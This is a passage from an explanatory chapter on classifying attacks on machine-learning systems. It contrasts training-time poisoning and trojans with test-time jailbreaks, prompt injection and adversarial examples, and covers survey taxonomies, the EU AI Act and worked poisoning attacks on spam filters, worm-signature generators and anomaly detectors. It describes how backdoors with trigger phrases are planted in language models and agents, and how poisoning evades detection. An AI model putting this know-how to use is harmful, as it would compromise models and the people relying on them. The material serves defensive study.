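Recent work on language models makes the same choice, though few surveys make it without exceptions. The strictest is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), in which Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined how many kinds of attack the public benchmarks test. They count only attacks carried out through the model's input interface during deployment, without access to the weights or the training process. Most are jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. Others are prompt injections, where the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page.

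Iyer and colleagues exclude data poisoning, trojans and tampering with weights for three reasons. Other surveys already cover these attacks, the attacks require "a fundamentally different threat model", and a narrower scope allows more complete coverage of the remaining attacks. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers and merged the results into 2,521 groups. The same process identified 414 types of training-phase attack, which they released with their data but kept out of the analysis.

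The exclusion suits the paper's purpose. Its grid sorts attacks by four targets and six techniques, and defines each technique by the layer of defence it bypasses, such as an input filter. Someone who poisons training data does not have to bypass an input filter, so poisoning does not fit naturally into the grid. The three main benchmarks examined in the paper cover at most six of the 24 cells. Because the grid is limited to test-time attacks, that figure would probably overstate coverage of all attacks on language models. The boundary is not entirely strict, since one category, attacks that interfere with how the model generates its output, includes some that require access to the model's internals.

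In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey agents, systems that connect a language model to tools and other software so that it can act. They concentrate on risks that are unique to agents or much worse in them. They exclude attacks on the model's internals because, they argue, agents do not make these fundamentally worse. Yet their example of such an attack is model inversion, which does not involve a trojan, and they list planting a trojan among their six routes of attack. They group it with attacks by insiders, which they consider the most severe kind but less practical.

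They classify attacks by the access an attacker has when he executes the attack, not by the access he needed to prepare it. Trojans are awkward to classify this way because the person who planted one may once have had inside access but may now need only a way to present the trigger. They still count him as an insider.

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) cover only prompt injection, which sounds like a purely test-time attack. Even so, two of the 37 attack papers they collected involve poisoned training data. They class training datasets, along with the documents an agent retrieves, as supply-chain inputs and label them "partially trusted", while most of the works they reviewed treat such inputs as trusted. Limiting the survey to prompt injection does not keep trojans out, because an attacker can use poisoned training data to make a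 model respond to an injected trigger.

Iyer and colleagues can leave training-phase attacks to other reviews that already cover them. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) has one table for threats during development, mostly poisoning and supply-chain attacks, and another for threats in operation. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, also divides attacks by phase. It attributes the popularity of inference-phase attacks to their requiring no change to the model's parameters. Some reviews cover only the training stage, including *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025).

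### Different access, defenders and remedies

Training-time and test-time attacks usually differ in who can carry them out, who can prevent them and how. This is a better reason to survey them separately than timing alone, since a single attack can be planted during training and used at test time.

The first argument for leaving training-time attacks out is that the attacker needs access to the training data, which can be hard to get. A passer-by can fool the sign model with an adversarial example by putting a sticker on a road sign. To poison the model, he would have to get pictures into a dataset he may never have heard of, before a training run whose date he does not know. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that threat models that simply assume access may also be unrealistic for language models, because developers supervise the people who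 write and annotate the data for later stages of training, and can restrict access to the data or encrypt them.

The argument is strongest for data that a developer commissions. It is weaker for pretraining, the first and largest stage, because developers typically collect that text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) cites earlier arguments that manipulating parts of such datasets is practical, but acknowledges that the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data is less well studied. *Multi-Faceted Studies* raises the same doubt about access to data that users collect for a model to read at test time. Difficulty of access is therefore a reason to study the stages separately and ask for evidence about each, but it does not make every training-time attack harder than a test-time one.

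The defender is usually different as well. The carmaker that buys the sign model can protect the cameras, restrict access to the device and watch for odd inputs, but it cannot remove a mislabelled stop sign from a dataset it has never seen. The curator who assembled the dataset or the supplier who trained the model can do that, but neither can do anything about a sticker that somebody puts on a road sign two years later. A chapter on screening dataset contributors would add little to a survey for operators unless the survey also told them what to demand from their suppliers.

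The remedies for training-time attacks therefore have almost nothing in common with those that Isakov and colleagues describe for devices. For data collection, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends recording where each item came from, removing duplicates, controlling who can change the dataset, and scanning for poison. For later training, it recommends auditing the data and running tests that compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. The remedies for devices include monitoring a user's queries for signs that the user is trying to copy the model, encrypting the weights in memory, and adding fake memory accesses so that someone who probes the wires cannot work out the architecture.

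The two sets of defences overlap little. A secure enclave, for example, is a protected region of a processor that keeps the rest of the machine from reading or altering what runs inside it. If the carmaker puts the sign model in an enclave, an intruder will find it much harder to steal or tamper with the weights, but the enclave will run trojaned weights just as it runs clean ones. Similarly, a perfect record of where every training picture came from will not stop anyone from designing an adversarial sticker.

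An author who covers only test-time attacks can go deeper and organise the work around the defences available to an operator. The argument for leaving out training-time attacks is weaker when one company collects the data, trains the model and runs the service, since the curator and the operator then answer to the same management. It is also weaker when an operator fine-tunes a model on its own data, because the operator is then the curator for that stage. In such cases, separating the two kinds of attack is still a convenient way to divide up a book, but it no longer reflects who is responsible for what.

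### Three claims that are easily confused

The phrase "before deployment" can suggest any of these claims:

1. Poisoning and the planting of trojans happen earlier than test-time attacks.
2. They need other defences.
3. They do not threaten the deployed model.

The surveys justify their exclusions with the claims about timing and defences, or with similar ones. Isakov and colleagues rely on timing, and so in effect does Goodfellow, whose definition depends on the stage at which the attacker supplies the data. Serban and colleagues cite the attacker's capabilities, and Iyer and colleagues cite the threat model as a whole, which fairly directly implies that a defender needs other tools. None of them claims that a trojan is harmless once the model is in use, but a reader can still get that impression, especially from a survey that is presented as covering attacks on deployed networks and lists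 only what happens after deployment.

The claim about timing does not establish that the deployed model is safe from training-time attacks. Fixing the weights at deployment prevents later changes, but if the carmaker received the trojaned weights $w'$, it deploys $w'$. The conclusion also requires assuming that the weights were uncompromised when they arrived.

Surveys of adversarial examples add the premise that the model has not been tampered with when they define their subject. Yuan and colleagues stipulate that nobody can modify the training data or the model. Zhou and colleagues specify a model that is "well-trained and fixed", and only "fixed" concerns timing. These conditions are sensible because a researcher who wants to know what a sticker can do to an untampered model has to start with one. But adopting the same definition does not ensure that an operator's own model is untampered.

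The operator's tests are not enough to establish the missing premise. They would often catch poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy, but they give little assurance against a trojan, as Gu and colleagues' road-sign models showed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* also notes that typical evaluations can miss a trojan in a language model because the model misbehaves only under very specific conditions, such as a trigger phrase in the prompt.

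The claim that poisoning needs its own defences does not support leaving it out either. If it needs them, it is presumably worth defending against. If an operator's usual defences are the wrong kind, little will stop a trojan that gets past the supplier, which makes it a bigger problem for the deployed model than an attack the operator has prepared for.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes an attacker who does all his work before deployment, though all the harm comes afterward. He poisons the data used to fine-tune a model that will control an agent, then publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that, he cannot control the model, who uses it, or what software connects it to its tools. His trojan must therefore stay dormant in ordinary use, work across different users' software, and act reliably when the trigger appears.

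Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) handle such cases in *Agents of Chaos* by recording, for each attack on an agent, the point at which the attacker inserts something malicious and the condition that activates it. They note that the two may be far apart in time and involve different parts of the system. Their review includes trojans but leaves out adversarial examples that lead to no action by the agent, so its scope depends on an attack's consequences rather than its timing.

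Even the defences that Isakov and colleagues recommend include an example. Watermarks let the owner of a network prove from its outputs that a copy is stolen. In one of the works they cite, the watermark is a backdoor planted in the network. This method is useful only because the backdoor that the trainer put into the weights is still there when someone else has the network.

Some writers come closer to saying that training-time attacks pose little threat. Kim and colleagues call attacks from inside an agent less practical, and *Multi-Faceted Studies* questions whether attackers can reach the data. If they are right, operators have less to fear from trojans than a list of published attacks would suggest. But their claim is about how often attackers get access. Supporting it would take evidence from real datasets and suppliers, because the fact that an attack must happen before deployment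 doesn't show that access is rare.

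## The case for covering both kinds of attack

Researchers have different reasons for wanting training-time attacks included. Some accept the distinction between training-time and test-time attacks but put both in one taxonomy. Others think a two-way split is too coarse, so they divide a model's life cycle into several stages and look at where an attack enters, where it does harm and where someone could stop it.

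### Attacks that change training and attacks that don't

The first approach is older than the neural trojan. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, were concerned with security software that learns from examples, such as spam filters and intrusion detection systems, which sort network traffic into normal activity and break-ins. They classified attacks on such software along three axes:

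| Axis | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | *Causative*: the attacker alters training by influencing the training data | *Exploratory*: the attacker leaves training alone, and probes the system or analyses it offline |
| Security violation | *Integrity*: the system classifies an intrusion as normal | *Availability*: the system makes so many errors of both kinds that it becomes useless |
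| Specificity | *Targeted*: the attacker cares about one input or a few | *Indiscriminate*: the attacker accepts any success within a broad class |

Data poisoning is a causative attack and evasion is an exploratory one. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) give a longer version of the scheme in *The security of machine learning*. They point out that the axes are independent, so there are at least eight kinds of attack, and illustrate the scheme with a spam filter that its owner retrains from time to time.

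Suppose a spammer wants to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" In a causative integrity attack, he first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words a message contains treats the two as identical, so once it learns to accept the harmless version, it will also accept the advertisement. In an exploratory integrity attack, he leaves the training data alone and rewrites the advertisement with less common synonyms.

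Availability attacks also come in both kinds. A causative attacker mixes ordinary words into spam until the filter blocks ordinary mail. An exploratory attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. This second attack hardly involves the learning part of the system, and Barreno and colleagues say exploratory availability attacks on learning components are uncommon.

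The two integrity attacks have the same goal, which is a good reason to describe them together. If the filter's owner prepares only for synonyms, the spammer can switch to poisoning. The defences do differ, much as the people who survey test-time attacks say. Against causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues suggested penalising complicated models, so that a few points have less effect on the result. Against exploratory attacks, they suggested hiding information about the system. But for targeted attacks of both kinds, they suggested adding some randomness to the system. They called all these suggestions speculative.

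The 2010 paper also sets out the difference as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, the attacker chooses how to influence the data, and the defender then pays for each mistake. In the notation used earlier, with $w^{*}(D)$ for the weights that training produces from the dataset $D$ and $T$ for the inputs the model receives afterwards, the total cost is

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,T} C\big(x,\; f(x;\, w^{*}(D)),\; y\big)$$

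where $C$ is the cost of a particular output when the correct label is $y$. An exploratory attacker influences only $T$. A causative attacker influences $D$ as well, and he keeps his influence over $T$. The game therefore has room for trojans, although it predates the first ones by seven years: the attacker puts stamped and mislabelled stop signs into $D$, and stop signs with a yellow square into $T$.

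The line between the two kinds of attack depends on what the attacker influences, not on whether the attack comes before or after deployment. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that causative attacks may be easier against a system that keeps learning during use, because the attacker can steer its changes gradually.

### Six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues kept the same division nearly twenty years later. Their taxonomy for predictive models, those that classify or estimate, separates the training stage from the deployment stage. It uses one list of attacker objectives for both, so evasion and poisoning both appear as ways to violate a model's integrity. They note that an attack on availability can begin at either stage but that people typically experience its effects at deployment.

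The taxonomy then connects each attack with what the attacker must be able to do. There are six capabilities:

| Capability | What it means | Attacks that involve it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify training examples | Data poisoning of every kind, including trojans |
| Model control | Change the weights, or send false updates in federated learning, where many devices train one model together | Model poisoning |
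| Testing data control | Alter the inputs of a deployed model | Evasion and trojans |
| Label limit | Submit training examples without choosing their labels | Clean-label poisoning and clean-label trojans |
| Source code control | Change the training algorithm or a library it uses | Trojans, by another route |
| Query access | Send inputs and see the answers | Evasion without knowledge of the model, attempts to make the model slow or expensive to run, and many attacks on privacy |

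An attacker who cannot choose the labels typically needs to poison more of the training data to plant a trojan.

Most of these attacks need access to only one kind of data. The passer-by with an adversarial sticker alters a test input, and the retailer who wants a spam filter to block her competitor influences only the training data. A trojan planted through poisoned data needs access to both training data and test inputs, a requirement that Vassilev and colleagues consider unique to trojans.

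That claim may be too strong. Barreno and colleagues describe a 2006 attack by Newsome and colleagues on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise computer viruses from features shared by its samples. The attacker adds a useless feature to every malicious sample that the program trains on, so the program learns to treat it as a necessary part of the virus. He then releases a version without that feature, which the program fails to detect. This is rather like a trojan in reverse, because the failure occurs when the pattern is missing. The spammer who rearranges his advertisement also acts twice. Whether such cases count depends on what "control" means. Vassilev and colleagues define control of test data as adding perturbations to test inputs, and a virus writer who leaves something out of his own virus may not meet that definition.

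### The argument from the trigger

One argument for covering trojans alongside test-time attacks is that a trojan needs a trigger as well as a compromised model. It does nothing until the trigger appears in an input, and the trigger arrives at test time through the camera, just as an adversarial sticker does. The harm therefore occurs at test time, and a list of the ways an attacker can make a deployed model fail is incomplete without trojans.

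Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment supports the premise. The yellow sticker did limited harm to an untampered network, and the trojaned network read clean signs well, but the trojaned network failed badly on signs with the sticker. An investigator who tested only the trojaned network on clean signs, or only the sticker on an untampered network, would not have expected this failure.

Someone could still defend leaving trojans out by arguing that the trigger input is nearly harmless to an honestly trained model. On this view, the fault lies in the weights, so the supplier should correct it. By contrast, even honestly trained models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a carmaker cannot solve that problem by asking for an untampered copy.

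This reply is right about who can repair the model, but that is a poor reason to leave the attack out. If the trigger is only an input, it belongs among the malicious inputs that a survey of test-time attacks is meant to cover. The carmaker can demand a clean copy only if it suspects its current copy contains a trojan. Until then, it has much the same options as it does against adversarial stickers. It can look for odd inputs or limit what the car does in response to a single sign.

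The reply also assumes that the person who presents the trigger is working with the person who planted the trojan. The person presenting it may be a stranger who has heard that yellow squares confuse this model, or may not be an attacker at all. Vassilev and colleagues cite face-recognition trojans whose triggers were sunglasses and earrings, and others that used natural reflections in an image. Someone wearing her own earrings could set off such a trojan by accident, so the person who planted it would not need to control any test input. The supplier would still be at fault, but an operator trying to understand a series of strange errors needs to know that triggers exist.

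### What European law will require

Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to address both training-time and test-time attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the AI Act's accuracy and security requirements for these systems. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must, where appropriate, "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" manipulation of the training data or of pre-trained components used in training, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

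The article names "data poisoning", "model poisoning" and "adversarial examples", but not trojans. A trojan that an outsider plants through the training data clearly counts as data poisoning. Model poisoning fits the case of a company that adapts someone else's trojaned model, as in the experiment with Swedish signs. It is less clear whether the article covers a company that installs finished weights without further training, because those weights are not a component "used in training", although the general duty in paragraph 5 may still apply. It is also debatable whether a dishonest trainer hired by the company is an unauthorised third party. The words "where appropriate" leave room for judgement about how much protection is enough.

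These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it. According to the National Law Review, that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products under EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028.

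### Five stages instead of two

Paragraph 1 of the same article asks for consistent accuracy and security throughout a system's life cycle. The second group of researchers starts from this idea. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, divide the life of an image classifier into five stages, according to what a defender controls at each:

| Stage | What the defender controls | Attacks that defences address | Example of a defence |
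|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The training data and the architecture | Trojans, adversarial examples | Find and remove poisoned pictures |
| Training | The training process | Trojans, adversarial examples | Train on adversarial examples with correct labels |
| Post-training | A finished model that may contain a trojan, and perhaps a small clean dataset | Trojans | Test the model for a trojan and try to remove it |
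| Deployment | The model as installed on a device or platform | Weight attacks | Check a signature that reveals altered weights |
| Inference | Only the inputs | Trojans, adversarial examples | Reject or clean a suspicious input |

"Pre-training" here means the preparation that comes before training begins, not the pretraining of a language model.

Weight attacks, which change the weights of a model that is already installed, are a separate class that is hard to place in any scheme with only two categories. They are not causative in Barreno and colleagues' sense, because the attacker has not influenced the training data, but it would be odd to call them exploratory when he has altered the model. Vassilev and colleagues can place them under model control, although they still define poisoning as happening at the training stage.

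Wu and colleagues associate trojans with the training stage, weight attacks with deployment, and adversarial examples with inference. However, defences against trojans appear at four of the five stages, and defences against weight attacks at only one. The stage where an attack enters is therefore a poor guide to where someone might stop it. This weakens the argument that trojans are not the operator's concern because they need different defences. An operator who controls only the inputs can still try to detect a trigger, though the existence of such methods does not show how well they work.

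A pre-training defence can itself involve training a network. In activation clustering, for example, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data. She then takes the features it computes for all the pictures in one class and splits them into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, one of them may consist of pictures with the trigger, and she can discard it before training the model she intends to use. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method failed against clean-label trojans in malware classifiers.

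Wu and colleagues mainly object to surveys that cover one attack at a time. Each survey sorts defences in its own way, so a reader cannot tell how a model would fare against several attacks together. Their example is adversarial training (second row of the table), which works against adversarial examples but may not work against a trojan planted through poisoned data. A developer who has read only about evasion could reasonably call her model robust when it may still be vulnerable to trojans.

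### Poisoning throughout a language-model system

A language model in use is usually part of a larger system, which may fetch documents, store information from earlier conversations and operate other software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* divides the life of such a system into eight stages: data collection; pretraining; later training to make the model helpful and safe; packaging and distribution; retrieval and memory; prompting; tool use; and deployment and maintenance.

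Poisoning can occur at many points in a model's development and use. An attacker may corrupt the pretraining text, the example instructions and answers used in later training, or the human preferences that developers use to decide which answers the model should favour. An attacker may also corrupt documents in a retrieval store, an agent's memory, a tool's description, or a benchmark used to test the model. The survey argues that the word "poisoning" is not enough by itself because it does not specify which of these the attacker has altered.

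The difference matters most during cleanup. If an attacker poisons a document that a system retrieves, the operator can delete or quarantine it. If the attacker poisons pretraining text, deleting the text afterwards does not change the weights, and the developer may have to retrain the model or withdraw it. The survey therefore recommends that organisations prepare separate procedures, because some incidents require isolating a memory and others require revoking a model.

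However, the survey defines poisoning as altering data or feedback so that the model *learns* what the attacker wants, which does not quite cover all these cases. A retrieved document can change an answer without changing the weights, and a corrupted benchmark changes only what people believe about the model. Placing poisoning at so many stages makes the similarities between these attacks easier to notice, but readers can no longer tell from the word whether anyone has tampered with the model.

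*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also follows attacks through a life cycle, but one with only three phases: before, during and after fine-tuning. It covers only attacks that involve a change to the model's weights, so it leaves out those that work purely through prompts or retrieved documents. It treats the poisoning of pretraining data as background because that requires different resources and defences. A life-cycle survey can therefore still exclude some kinds of attack. The eight-stage survey groups poisoned fine-tuning examples with poisoned documents in a retrieval store, whereas this one covers only the fine-tuning examples.

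Their narrower scope let them test attacks from one phase against defences from another. They found that a defence designed for a single phase rarely worked against attacks from other phases. This is better evidence for a life-cycle approach than a diagram of stages, because it shows that developers who protect one phase should not expect to have protected the others. It also gives some support to people who study the phases separately, who have long argued that the remedies differ.

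The results varied widely between models. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on earlier models but had less effect on recent open ones. Earlier work had reported that in larger models, a trojan planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to others, but it did not carry over at all in the models of one to four billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. They also found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples could weaken a model's safety training, so a loss of safety during fine-tuning does not prove that anyone attacked the model.

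Even Vassilev and colleagues arrange attacks on generative models differently, under headings that describe the attacker's route into the system more than the time of the attack. They put data poisoning and model poisoning together under supply-chain attacks, and give direct prompting and indirect prompt injection separate headings.

### One trojan under each scheme

Suppose a dishonest trainer plants the yellow-square trojan in the sign model, the carmaker installs the model, and a year later an accomplice puts a yellow square on a stop sign. The table below shows how each scheme classifies this attack. The eight-stage survey is about language models, so its row applies the scheme by analogy.

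| Scheme | Where the trojan belongs | What is easy to see | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Causative, against integrity | The trainer influenced training, and his side can still choose test inputs | A trojan written directly into the weights has no clear place |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation, with control of training and test data | The attack needs two actions | A year passed between them, during which others handled the model |
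| Wu and colleagues | Attack at training, defences at four stages | Several people had a chance to stop it | Somebody has to place the trigger |
| *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* | Data collection or training, then packaging and deployment | Responsibility changes hands at each boundary | The attacker changed the weights, unlike someone who poisons a retrieved document |
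| Li and colleagues | Before or during fine-tuning, if the trainer adapted an existing model | The flaw may have come with the original model | The same trojan is only background if the trainer started from scratch |

Classifying the stop-sign trojan under Barreno and colleagues' scheme takes some interpretation. They define an integrity attack as one in which the system accepts an intrusion as normal, and a stop sign is not an intrusion. In their 2010 paper, they consider only two classes and say that extending the analysis to more is not straightforward. It is also unclear whether the trojan is indiscriminate or targeted, because it works on nearly any stop sign, but only if the sign has the yellow square. They treat specificity as a continuous scale, so the trojan can fall somewhere in the middle.

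Classifying attacks as causative or exploratory would also separate two people who do exactly the same thing. A trainer's accomplice who sticks the yellow square on a sign is part of a causative attack. A stranger who discovers the square by experiment and does the same is carrying out an exploratory attack, because he had no influence on training. The difference doesn't matter to the driver of the car, but it would matter to the carmaker. The accomplice's involvement points to a dishonest supplier, whereas the carmaker would learn nothing from the stranger's about how the flaw got into the model.

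### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about how best to organise a survey, which evidence cannot settle, but it also depends on facts about how people build and run models.

If operators seldom train a model after deployment, deployment roughly separates training time from test time, and Isakov and colleagues' assumption does little harm. If they train it often, an attacker can poison a model that is already deployed. Attacks on a model's weights raise a similar problem. The reply that the fault arose before deployment assumes that the trojan came with the model, and it fails if an attacker can plant one while the model is running.

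For agents, the dispute is over whether stored text can have the same effect as training. A false memory can alter an agent's behaviour for months, as poisoned training data can, but it leaves the weights unchanged. The eight-stage survey's broad use of "poisoning" is more useful if this similarity matters in practice; otherwise, Li and colleagues' boundary is more useful.

A language model goes through several kinds of training after pretraining. If these usually remove trojans, an operator has less reason to worry about text that someone planted on the web years earlier. An operator could also safely set training-time attacks aside if it had a reliable test for trojans, since it could check each model on arrival and then concentrate on the inputs. Without such a test, it has to rely on the supplier's word or prepare for triggers it cannot identify in advance.

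## Does training end when a model is deployed?

Isakov and colleagues assume that poisoning must happen before deployment. This is true for a carmaker that installs the sign model and never changes its weights again, but many systems are retrained after deployment. Spam changes from month to month, so a spam filter gets worse unless its owner retrains it. The new training data are messages sent since the last training, including some from spammers.

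This undercuts the argument that training data are hard to reach. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe the attacker's access in terms of file permissions. He lacks "write" permission, so he cannot alter data the operator has already collected, but he has "append" permission, because anyone who can send the system a message can add to the data it will learn from.

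### Worms and spam

Some of the earliest poisoning attacks were on systems of this kind. Polygraph, the program that Newsome and colleagues misled with a useless extra feature, was built to recognise computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It collected suspicious network traffic, looked for recurring strings of bytes, and turned them into a signature that a firewall could use to block matching traffic. Its designers expected some harmless traffic to be collected by mistake, and reported that Polygraph still worked when harmless traffic made up 80% of the collection.

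*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that 50% noise was enough to mislead the signature generator Polygraph if the worm made the noise itself. The worm sends a decoy with every copy of itself. It scrambles most of its bytes each time it spreads, but it needs a few constant bytes to break into the next machine, and Polygraph has to find those constant bytes. The decoy leaves them out and repeats some random stretches of the copy it travels with.

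Polygraph groups suspicious traffic by merging the pairs whose shared strings are rarest in ordinary traffic. A worm shares more rare strings with its decoy than with another copy of the worm, so Polygraph pairs each worm with its decoy. Each resulting signature describes a single copy of the worm and misses the next one. Polygraph could also build a statistical signature, which added up scores for suspicious strings. To defeat this, the decoys carried fragments of text that appears in a moderate share of legitimate web requests, such as the name and version number of a browser. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm then blocked many legitimate requests. Perdisci and colleagues did not test the original software, because they had to write their own version from its published description.

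Polygraph learned a set of strings and scores, which are much simpler than a neural network's weights. But its designers had measured how well it tolerated accidents, which didn't show how well it would cope with an attacker.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. Their attacker can write the body of an email but not its header, and his messages always enter the training data correctly labelled as spam. He wants the filter to block so much legitimate mail that people switch it off and see his advertisements again.

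SpamBayes gives every word a score. Let $s$ be the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ the share of legitimate messages that do. The basic score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s+h}$$

Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, which counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker now sends 101 messages containing the word, and the filter learns them as spam. The word is now in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.83. A more common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack therefore raises the scores of fairly rare words most, and almost every email contains some. SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which reduces the effect.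 The filter then combines the scores of the words that give the strongest evidence into a score for the whole message. By default, it accepts a message that scores up to 0.15, treats one above 0.9 as spam and marks anything in between "unsure".

An attacker who knows nothing about his victim's mail can put a whole dictionary into each message. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and also the 90,000 most common words in an archive of online discussions, including slang and common misspellings. They added the messages to a training set of 10,000 emails. With the second list, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker's messages were only 1% of the total. But when they were 2% of the total, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, so an operator who checked the volume of text would probably notice the attack.

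An attacker who wants to block a particular email needs fewer words. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who tries to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client by sending the client spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. They ran this attack on 20 target emails, with 300 attack messages and a mailbox of 5,000. (The paper gives the attack messages as 16% of the original number, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in a target, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

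They also tested a check that an operator could run before each retraining. For each new message, the operator trains a small filter with and without it and compares how many legitimate emails each version classifies correctly. If including the message lowers that number too much, the operator leaves it out of the training data. In a small trial, the check caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the contractor's messages because the email they were meant to block had not arrived yet and so could not be used in the comparison.

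### Dragging a running mean

The spam filter learns in weekly batches. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that can learn from every input as it arrives. Their detector is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary data look like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Theirs represents each web request as a point in a space with many dimensions and keeps the mean $c$ of the points it has learned from. It accepts a new point $x$ if

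$$\lVert x - c \rVert \le r$$

where the radius $r$ is fixed in advance. Network traffic changes with the time of day and with the software people use, so the detector keeps updating $c$ with the points it accepts.

The attacker has a malicious request $A$ that lies outside the radius. He first sends a harmless request on the boundary, on the side facing $A$. The detector accepts it and moves its mean slightly towards $A$. The boundary moves too, so his next request can lie a little further out. If $A$ starts four radii from the mean, the detector will accept it once the mean has moved three radii towards it. Kloft and Laskov prove that, for a detector that works this way, placing every request on the boundary in the direction of $A$ is an optimal strategy.

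How many points he needs depends on how much the detector remembers. Suppose it starts with $n$ points and keeps everything. The first attack point is then one of $n+1$, so it moves the mean by $r/(n+1)$. The next moves it by $r/(n+2)$, and each one after that has a smaller effect than the last. After $i$ attack points, the total shift in radii is

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

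To shift the mean by $D$ radii, the attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points. With 100 starting points and a shift of three radii, this lower limit is 1,909 points, and adding up the series term by term gives the exact number, 1,919.

A detector that never forgets anything also becomes slow to follow honest changes in the traffic. An operator can avoid this by fixing the number of points at $n$ and discarding one whenever another arrives. In the simplest version, each new point replaces an imaginary point that lies exactly at the mean:

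$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

Now every boundary point moves the mean by $r/n$, however many came before it, and the total shift is $D_i = i/n$. Three radii take 300 points instead of about 1,900. The gap widens quickly for larger shifts:

| Shift of the mean, in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps all data (at least) | Points needed if it holds 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
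| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 10 | about 2.2 million | 1,000 |

Other ways of discarding points are no safer. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov extend their pessimistic conclusion to dropping the oldest point. Dropping the point nearest to the new one keeps the remaining data varied, but in their simulations the mean still moved at a steady rate, and in spaces with many dimensions it moved faster than under the simplest rule.

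The choice of memory mattered less in their own data than the large shifts in the table suggest. They recorded real web requests to a research institute and compared them with 20 classes of known exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary. Against a detector with 1,000 points, an attacker needs about 179 attack points to get the most distant exploit accepted if the memory is fixed, and about 196 if the detector keeps every point. Keeping every point protects against requests that look very strange, but these exploits looked almost normal.

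So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a busy server, honest users send most of it, and their requests pull the mean back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the traffic. When the mean has moved by $D$ radii, each attack point pulls it a further $r/n$ outwards, while an honest point pulls it back by $Dr/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the mean can't be expected to move further than

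$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

no matter how long the attack goes on. To hold the mean three radii away, the attacker would have to send three quarters of all traffic. The exploits in the experiment were much closer, and for them the formula gives shares between 5.5% and 15.2%. That could be very expensive on a popular site, though presumably much less so on a quiet one.

This calculation is flawed because the detector may begin to reject honest requests once the mean has moved, and those requests then stop pulling the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator watch the rate of false alarms and, if it passes a limit, restore an earlier mean and switch learning off for a while. They simulated an attack on a detector that held a fixed number of points, using an exploit for which the predicted threshold was 15.2% of traffic. The attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The prediction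 is close, even though their analysis assumes an attacker who knows the detector's exact state at all times. But it covers one very simple detector, and nobody can work out a comparable limit for a large neural network by hand.

### Learning from other people's phones

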